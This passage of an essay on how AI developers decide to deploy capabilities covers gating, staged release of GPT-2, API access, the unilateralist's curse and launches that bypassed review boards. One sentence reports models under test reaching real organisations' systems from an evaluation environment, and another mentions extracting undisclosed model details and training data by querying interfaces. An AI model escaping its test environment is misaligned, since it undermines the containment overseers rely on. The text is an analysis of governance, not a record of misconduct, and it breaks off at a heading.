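# How AI developers decide to deploy a capability, and how capabilities get deployed without a decision

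## What a deployment decision is, and how AI gets deployed without one

An AI developer deploys a system when it makes the system available for real use by the public, selected customers or its own staff. A deployment decision is the choice to do that. For frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time, the choice can involve extensive testing and the approval of senior executives. Sometimes an ability comes into use without anyone choosing to deploy it, because it exists and nobody stopped it. Since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, companies and governments have tried safeguards meant to ensure that someone actually decides before a new ability reaches people.

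A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not its developer intended or tested it. A model is the trained artefact that has the capability. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input into an output. A product is what people use, such as a chat window or a coding tool, and it surrounds the model with instructions, filters and connections to other software. The same model may draft letters in one product and run commands on a company's servers in another, so examining the first product reveals little about the second.

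### Degrees of deployment

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose components can all be downloaded. For most purposes, four levels are enough: internal use, selected customers, a public interface and open weights.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, often before any release. The developer can switch the model off at will. The model has few users, but it can have wide access to the company's systems. Unlike an external chatbot, an internal research system may be able to execute code on company servers and modify production systems (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

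Release to selected customers depends on access gating, which limits a capability to users who meet set conditions, such as a verified identity or an approved purpose. The developer can revoke access, although Solaiman notes that it cannot fully monitor whether users share passwords or screens. If the developer offers a public interface instead, it can monitor and limit use, and can later withdraw the interface.

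Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can neither recall them nor control their use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Filters and account bans stop working because they run on the developer's servers. Safety training is then the only protection that still applies, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives when other people train the model further. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between what a developer makes available and what people have the resources and skill to use. A lack of resources or skill keeps some people from using a published model right away, but the developer doesn't control that barrier either.

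The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommends deploying in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Even a reversible deployment is only partly reversible, because a developer that withdraws a hosted model stops further use of it but can't undo the harm already done.

### What makes a decision explicit

An admission decision is a recorded choice by a named person or body, based on stated evidence, to allow a stated use of a capability. It has seven elements.

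- A trigger, meaning an event that obliges somebody to decide. The end of training is one. Another is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer fixes in advance and at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The UK government also suggests a new assessment after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or when a model gains access to tools.
- Evidence, such as test results and experience with earlier models. Developers increasingly arrange it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.
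- A criterion for accepting the residual risk, preferably one that predates the results. The UK document offers "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from other industries, as an example.
- A named decider who is able to refuse. The formal approval of such a person or body is a sign-off. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, insist on an identifiable person, because a committee or a job title cannot explain itself afterwards. Microsoft's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, gives the final decision to certain executive officers "or their delegates". That fixes the seniority of the decider and leaves the name open.
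- A record, which somebody writes before the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who took it, whether anyone could still undo it and what happened next. The system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, covers only part of that.
- A stated scope. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of opening a system to 1,000 beta users through a chat console. Approval on those terms does not stretch to a public launch, or to a version that can send email.
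- Conditions under which approval lapses. The American drug law of 1962, US Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962), orders the government to withdraw approval if new evidence shows a drug to be unsafe under the conditions of use on which the approval rested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for something similar in AI agents: clear criteria for update and retraction as well as for release.

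A gate is a point in a process that a project cannot pass until it meets a stated condition or a named person approves. Setting up a gate is easier than making sure that the approver understands what they are approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes two pressures that work against this understanding: a faster pace that leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI-generated documents that look coherent without any human understanding behind them. Signing such a document meets the formal requirements for an admission decision but involves little actual judgment.

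### Five routes to deployment by default

A capability is deployed by default when it comes into use without an admission decision. Often the company has a review process, but the capability bypasses it or passes through it unexamined.

The first way AI gets deployed without a decision is that the company fixes the launch plan before the review. For example, a safety team might receive a finished model on Monday when the sales department has already advertised a Friday launch. The team can still fill in its review form, but it can no longer refuse the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the problem starts even earlier, because a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and previous ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable.

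A developer can also decide to deploy a general model while knowing only some of its abilities, so the others ship unexamined. A company that tests a model as a customer-service assistant also ships whatever hacking ability the model has. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem": a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer neither predicted nor detected, and users may later discover them.

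Internal use is a third route to deployment, and usually no event prompts a decision about it. For example, an engineer might connect a newly trained model to the company's code because it works better than the old one, and within a week the whole team might depend on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal deployment may be largely ungoverned.

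Silent change is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the developer does not tell users about, or that nobody separately approved. For example, if a developer rewrites an assistant's hidden instructions without a new approval, the approval on file describes only the earlier version. The fifth route, leaks and misconfiguration, can happen without anyone choosing to deploy. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic reached real organisations' systems from an evaluation environment.

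### Two default rules

Any approval process needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. The launch goes ahead if the rule is "ship unless someone objects" and waits if the rule is "hold unless someone approves".

American drug regulation has used both an objection rule and an approval rule. Clarke, in *50 Years*, an article for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts that before 1962 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing if the agency did not object. Congress began requiring an affirmative decision before any sale after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of European children. An objection rule works when a reviewer examines the application carefully, as happened with thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, found the company's data incomplete and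 refused approval despite pressure to approve the drug, which kept it off the American market.

An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose that under the objection rule nobody reviews 30% of harmful launches, and that reviewers miss 20% of the harmful launches they do examine. Then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of harmful launches go ahead. Under the approval rule, reviewers examine every launch, so 20% of harmful launches go ahead. Now suppose there are 100 harmful launches and 1,000 harmless ones, 30% of the harmless launches also escape review under the objection rule, each review takes four weeks, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless launches they examine.

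| Invented example | Ship unless someone objects | Hold unless someone approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful launches that reach users | 44 | 20 |
| Harmless launches that wait for review | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total delay to harmless launches, in weeks | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Harmless launches refused in error | 35 | 50 |

The approval rule stops 24 more harmful launches, but it adds 1,200 weeks of delay and 15 wrongful refusals of good products. That is 50 weeks of delay and about 0.6 wrongful refusals for each harmful launch it stops. If only 10 of the launches were harmful instead of 100, both figures would be ten times as high.

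The gain of 24 percentage points is the share of harmful launches that used to escape review (0.3) multiplied by the share that reviewers catch (0.8), so careless review shrinks it. The approval rule also raises the number of reviews from 770 to 1,100. If the extra load raised the reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 44%, the gain would disappear.

That worry is realistic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same switch for new chemicals in 2016, when a new law required it to make a formal risk determination on every submission. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* (the Toxic Substances Control Act), the agency had previously made determinations on about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from further review, after which they could go to market. Under the new law, its workload rose about fivefold. Congress's auditor, the Government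 Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2023 that the agency typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays, though the sample was too small to generalise from. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* observes that delay may even reduce safety, since it can keep potentially safer new chemicals from replacing existing ones.

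The EPA rarely refused a new chemical outright. Between June 2016 and April 2025, it completed 2,267 reviews of new-chemical notices and barred or suspended 23 chemicals, about 1%. A court later threw out nine of those orders. The EPA allowed 1,001 chemicals with restrictions and 777 without, and companies withdrew the remaining 466 notices. Some of the withdrawals may have been refusals in effect. Even so, the EPA mostly used the approval rule to attach conditions.

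An organisation can also have the approval rule in writing and abandon it in one evening. NASA's readiness reviews required contractors to certify in writing that their parts of the space shuttle were fit to fly. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, because cold might keep the O-rings in the booster joints from sealing. NASA officials attacked the reasoning, and the engineers could not quantify their concern when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally the contractor had to prove that it was ready. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the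 engineers had objected. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

### Delay, refusal and reversibility

The main objection to holding back a capability is that doing so prevents benefits as well as harms. Gans adds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that it may also limit what regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by watching real use, faster adoption generally reveals those harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

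Reviewers may also lean towards refusal out of self-interest, because a bad approval leads to victims and an inquiry, while the people who miss out after a bad refusal mostly don't know it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away sick patients. They propose judging a decision by the record of how it was made, not by its outcome, and not scoring reviewers on how many deployments they stop. This protects a reviewer who reasonably approved something that went wrong, but it does less about one who refuses too often. That reviewer should have to give written reasons and meet a deadline, just as an approver does.

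Both complaints identify real drawbacks of the approval rule. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the invented example, it is worthwhile if an average harmful launch does more damage than 50 weeks of delay plus the loss of 0.6 of a harmless product. A model that helps a novice make a weapon easily does that much damage, while a feature that recommends bad restaurants does far less. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that, by default, people should not deploy a system whose workings they cannot inspect unless it clearly improves matters. But nearly every developer believes that its product improves matters, so the default has little effect until somebody else checks that belief.

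Reversibility separates the cases better. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so holding back preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives later. The model assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gain than society does. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The firm may go as slowly as it likes below the cap. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman) likewise finds that adoption should be gradual while society learns about the risks.

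Gans's case for speed is strongest when a launch can be undone, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's case for restraint assumes that it cannot, so they disagree less than they seem to. A developer can reasonably ship a small change to a hosted product unless someone objects, provided somebody is watching and has the authority to roll it back. Open-weight releases should follow the approval rule. If the 24 extra harmful launches in the example are behind an interface, the developer can find them and switch them off, but if they are published weights, they are permanent.

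## Staged release and access through an interface, 2019 to 2022

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, researchers usually published their language models in full. Google had done so with its influential model BERT less than six months earlier. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, ending with the full model. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet.

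### The four releases of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing as the uses that worried the company. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model and that other researchers could reproduce it. It hoped that limiting how many did so at first would give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to return to the subject in six months but announced no further releases. It did not adopt what it called a "staged release" until May, as MIT Technology Review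 reported.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A much smaller model for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Followed research with partners on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, with no strong evidence of misuse so far |

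Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also gave the two larger versions to outside partners and published about 250,000 sample outputs per model so that researchers could work on detecting machine-generated text.

By August 2019, OpenAI had four research partners studying GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Cornell University studied whether people fall for generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone trains the model further on a particular subject.

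Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% said GPT-2's articles were, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated GPT-2's articles and chosen which to use, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% figure probably overstates what the model could do on its own.

OpenAI also worried about detecting machine-written text. It thought a detector in real use would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing ones reached the low to mid 90s. This difference matters a lot because people write most text. Suppose a website has 10,000 posts, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all the synthetic posts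 and only about 10 human ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains why the company published the full model in November. The Cornell team had asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release. Because this reasoning compares each version only with the one before, a developer could release a series of slightly more credible models without ever considering whether the total increase was acceptable. OpenAI also wanted to help researchers detect the model's output and to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. By then, others had released larger language models.

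In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model. By November the Middlebury researchers had trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, well short of the accuracy OpenAI had thought necessary. OpenAI released the model anyway. That may have been right for a model this weak, but OpenAI had set no criterion beforehand, so nobody outside could tell which findings would have counted as a failure.

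The partners also depended on OpenAI for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large general-purpose models, proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets a model early. The survey argues that auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### The objections, and a replica from two students

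Many critics thought that OpenAI was after publicity. It had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, and their stories came out with the announcement, one under the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that journalists had used the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where it means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could fix the public's susceptibility to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

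The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote on his blog that the work was good but ordinary. He saw nothing to gain from withholding it, because any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced it within a month or two. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that withholding it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from building their own copy.

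Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, pointed out that open publication also lets researchers check each other's claims. He thought that society copes with deceptive technology by learning about it, just as people shrug off doctored photographs because they know about Photoshop. The comparison works better for fake news than for spam, because spam does its damage through volume, and knowing that machines can write phishing emails does not reduce the number that arrive. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an opposing article in The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that social media had never been so important as a source of truth.

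Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident that the model would do more good than harm, and that the company was considering giving vetted researchers access. The partnerships that began in May gave a few institutions this access. OpenAI had agreed with critics from the start that others could replicate the model, and claimed only that its approach would delay this.

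Staged release delayed public access to a model of GPT-2's full size by about six months. In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, along with the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica that scored similarly on most of the tests they ran. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built it, mostly by adapting the code of another model. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The group released the weights because it thought that many others could replicate the model, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting generated text. After that, OpenAI could still decide when to publish its own model but could no longer keep a similar one from the public.

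Some developers followed OpenAI's example in the meantime. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, chose not to release a large version of GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, the model whose code the Brown students adapted.

OpenAI and its former staff still disagree about what the episode showed. In 2025 the company described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's power, Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage, who had worked on the release, answered that OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the company was now putting the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, as happened to the engineers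 before the Challenger launch. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has drawn a more sceptical lesson, warning against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Access through an interface

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. At first customers could only send and receive text. Later they could also fine-tune the model, but the weights stayed with OpenAI.

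*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the general theory. Developers can treat software as information to hand over, or as a tool that people use without having a copy of it. In structured access, the developer restricts what users can do with the system and prevents them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The aim is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while keeping safe ones available. Shevlane considers cloud services the best way to do this, because software on a user's own computer is much easier to alter. The restricted releases of 2026 are based on the same idea.

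| What the developer wants to do | Through an interface | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Link each request to an account and look for risky patterns | Cannot see what users do |
| Limit | Cap the number of requests, filter content, refuse some uses | Relies on licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Correct | Replace the model or filter for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, but the old one keeps circulating |
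| Withdraw | Close an account or shut the service | Cannot recall copies |

A cap on requests matters most for harms that need volume, such as spam. Solaiman notes that developers can raise the cap for applications they have already cleared, so trusted customers lose little. Developers can also withdraw access quickly. In 2022 Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out that it could generate disinformation.

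Downloads are harder to restrict even when the developer picks the recipients, because any of them can pass the file on. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked this way in 2023. Users can also improve a model after publication. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such improvements can take a model well beyond what its developer tested, so even a sound pre-release evaluation may become outdated.

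One weakness of interfaces is that a determined user can learn a good deal about a model from its answers alone. EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Other researchers have recovered pieces of training data from language models by querying them.

Interfaces also restrict outside researchers, who can study only what the interface exposes, on terms the developer sets. Solaiman warns that this concentrates power in a few large companies. The companies also have a commercial reason to prefer interfaces, since they can charge for every request. Between 2019 and 2022, language models with more than about six billion parameters tended to stay closed, especially at large companies, but caution may explain only part of that. Exceptions included Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model, which researchers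 could download, and BLOOM, which was published by BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers.

### What a clean stage can rule out

A developer that offers a system through an interface can count how many people have used the system and how many users it has caught causing harm. OpenAI never had either number for GPT-2. With both, the developer can then consider what a release stage without any harmful event proves.

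Suppose each user has the same small probability p of causing a certain harm, independently of the others. The chance that n users produce no cases is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3 at that value, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 10,000 users without a case, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, opening the system to 100 million people would lead to 30,000 cases. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 users are too few to establish that. To lower the upper limit to 100 cases among 100 million users, the developer would need 3 million users without a case.

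A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to expand a release. If each stage has k times as many users as the one before, a stage with no cases of harm could still be followed by about 3k cases in the next. That is 30 cases for tenfold growth, and 30,000 for a jump from 10,000 users to 100 million. A developer that expands tenfold at a time and stops when something goes wrong can therefore keep the damage small, provided that 30 cases are tolerable, which is true of offensive replies but not of epidemics.

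All this assumes that the developer notices every case. If it notices one in ten, the bound is ten times as high, and the 30,000 cases become 300,000. With GPT-2, OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights they downloaded. It reported finding no code, documentation or instances of misuse, only some online discussion of spam and phishing, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. No bound can be calculated from these findings without the number of users and the share of misuse that OpenAI would have noticed.

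The bound also doesn't carry over to a different model. Each stage of GPT-2's release brought a stronger version, so good behaviour by users of the 355-million-parameter version was weak evidence about the full one. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar point to Nolan, that releasing and learning as you go works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was not minor. According to Solaiman, researchers who compared the two found a significantly higher risk that GPT-3 would generate extremist text.

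Staged release also misses harms that take longer to appear than a stage lasts. Four weeks is too short to reveal a fraud that takes six months to set up, or users slowly coming to rely on bad advice. The stages of GPT-2's release lasted about three months each, and Solaiman thinks serious research on social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

Malicious users are the hardest case because they are rare and choose when to act. If one user in 50,000 is a capable attacker, a stage of 10,000 users has an 82% chance of including none, while an audience of 100 million includes about 2,000. Vetting early users makes the trial safer by further reducing the number of attackers, but it also makes an absence of misuse less informative. An attacker who gets in may also wait for the stronger version rather than reveal a method that the developer could block.

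It makes more sense to look for such harms on purpose. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on extremist material and examined what it produced. A study like this can show that a harm is possible, which watching 10,000 ordinary users might never do, but not how often it will happen. A failed attempt to produce the harm may only mean that the testers weren't ingenious enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

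Even a developer with excellent evidence controls only its own release. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own fallible estimate of whether the action is good, only the most optimistic party has to approve for the action to happen. The action therefore happens too often, even if everyone means well and the estimates are right on average.

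Suppose five developers can each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. If one of the original five resolves never to publish, the risk falls only from 41% to 34%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position give weight to the others' judgments and avoid acting alone. If the five developers published a model only when at least three judged it safe, the chance of a wrongful release would be about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it to 1 in 100,000. But if each developer also had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, at least one would block it 41% of the time under that rule.

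Connor Leahy, a student, nearly acted alone before following something like this advice. In June 2019 he announced that he had built his own full-size copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July, and he asked readers to convince him that he was wrong. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to publish. Leahy still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he concluded that developers would one day build something truly dangerous and would need a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. Withholding his copy turned out to be a small sacrifice, because it performed much worse than the original. His *Addendum* reported that on one test of word prediction, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63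 and his copy scored 109.47.

His case also shows that developers do not decide independently, although the 41% figure is calculated as if they did. They read the same research and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all five are always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrongful release is only 10%. Voting would not reduce that chance, because the majority is wrong whenever any developer is.

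Competition pushes developers toward release. On 1 October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He urged doing it "soon, before Stability or someone else does", and said that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in a 2026 lawsuit. When a developer expects a rival to publish, holding back looks pointless, and its own chance of publishing rises above 10%.

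Existing releases have a similar effect. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A developer in this position can fairly argue that one more release adds little. Its competitors can argue the same about the next model, and freely available capability rises even though no single release seems to raise it much.

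The number of potential publishers also grows as training gets cheaper. Willison noted in another post that by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

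## Launches that outran or bypassed review, 2022 to 2024

A developer that keeps a model behind an interface can withdraw it later, but someone still has to decide when to release it. In 2021 OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint board to review their most capable models before release. Microsoft then tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval, and in 2024 some of its researchers published a model that had not undergone a compulsory test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its directors, and later gave staff nine days to safety-test GPT-4o. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model about a week after offering it to selected researchers.

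### The Deployment Safety Board

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviews it before its first release or before its use in a further product, according to an account Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit. Staff write up which risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. They may add results from outside evaluators and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The review also covers "capability discovery", a search for abilities nobody has noticed. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, because its filters and instructions can reduce risks that the model poses on its own.

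A company that followed this procedure would make something close to an admission decision. But the procedure starts only if people agree that a release is taking place. An engineer who turns on a new model for some of a search engine's users may call that a test, and a manager may assume that the approval of an old version covers an improved one.

### GPT-4 on Bing in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without clearance from the DSB. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

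Madhyamam adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps staff objected and the directors never heard about it.

Microsoft's account of how it tested its Bing chatbot changed over time. The company launched the chatbot publicly in February 2023, and users soon got it to reveal that its name was Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sydney had rattled users months earlier, apparently during tests in India and Indonesia, with one complaint dating from November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may well have been accurate about 2020, when GPT-4 did not exist, but Microsoft left out the later test.

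In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some of the staff suspected Microsoft had put a newer version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

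During the test, people in India using an existing search engine unknowingly received answers from a model that the DSB had not cleared.

### Disputes over what the board had approved

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI shipped the other two anyway, they were silent changes to GPT-4. Either way, directors who believed all three had been approved had no reason to ask about them.

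Another dispute came out in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the board anyway, AI Directory reported.

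Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, with no safety review. If he and Murati meant the same model, they cannot both be right. Murati's account deserves more weight because she was speaking under oath about something she had handled herself, while Molo was arguing a client's case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the suit was about the company's charitable mission, not the review of any one model.

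Molo also put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues would agree, since they want to judge a decision by how people made it. If a director excuses a skipped review because nothing went wrong, executives also learn that they can skip the next one.

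According to Murati, the review happened because one executive doubted what she had heard and checked with the person who would know. Directors were less able to check. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They could have relied less on the CEO's word if the DSB had sent its written approvals directly to them.

### ChatGPT and the directors

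OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and called it a "research preview". Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had received no warning: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI referred PYMNTS to an earlier statement in which its chairman, Bret Taylor, said an outside review had found that product safety was not why the directors fired Altman in November 2023. That finding concerns the firing and does not contradict Toner's account of the launch.

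OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's public test, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Business Standard relayed. OpenAI therefore had time to tell its own directors. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would steal attention from the new Bing, so Microsoft was already discussing the commercial consequences.

It is less clear that the directors should have had a vote. Schizer told the court that a nonprofit's board oversees the executives and does not manage the organisation. On that view, executives could approve a chatbot on their own, and Toner's complaint is that the directors could not oversee a launch they did not know about. The model was also not a major advance, since paying developers had already been using closely related models through OpenAI's API. The main novelty was a free chat window that anyone could use.

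ChatGPT's chat window changed who used the technology. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months, and Platformer described them as ranging from elementary school children to state-backed influence operations. Approval of a research preview is poor evidence that anyone had considered those uses. This is how a general model ships with many of its capabilities unexamined, though in this case the scale and variety of use were more surprising than any hidden ability.

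OpenAI could have made the preview a real stage by limiting the number of accounts. If it had stopped at 100,000, for example, someone would have had to look at what those people were doing and decide whether to admit more. Because registration was open, ChatGPT grew to a thousand times that number without anyone having to make that decision.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

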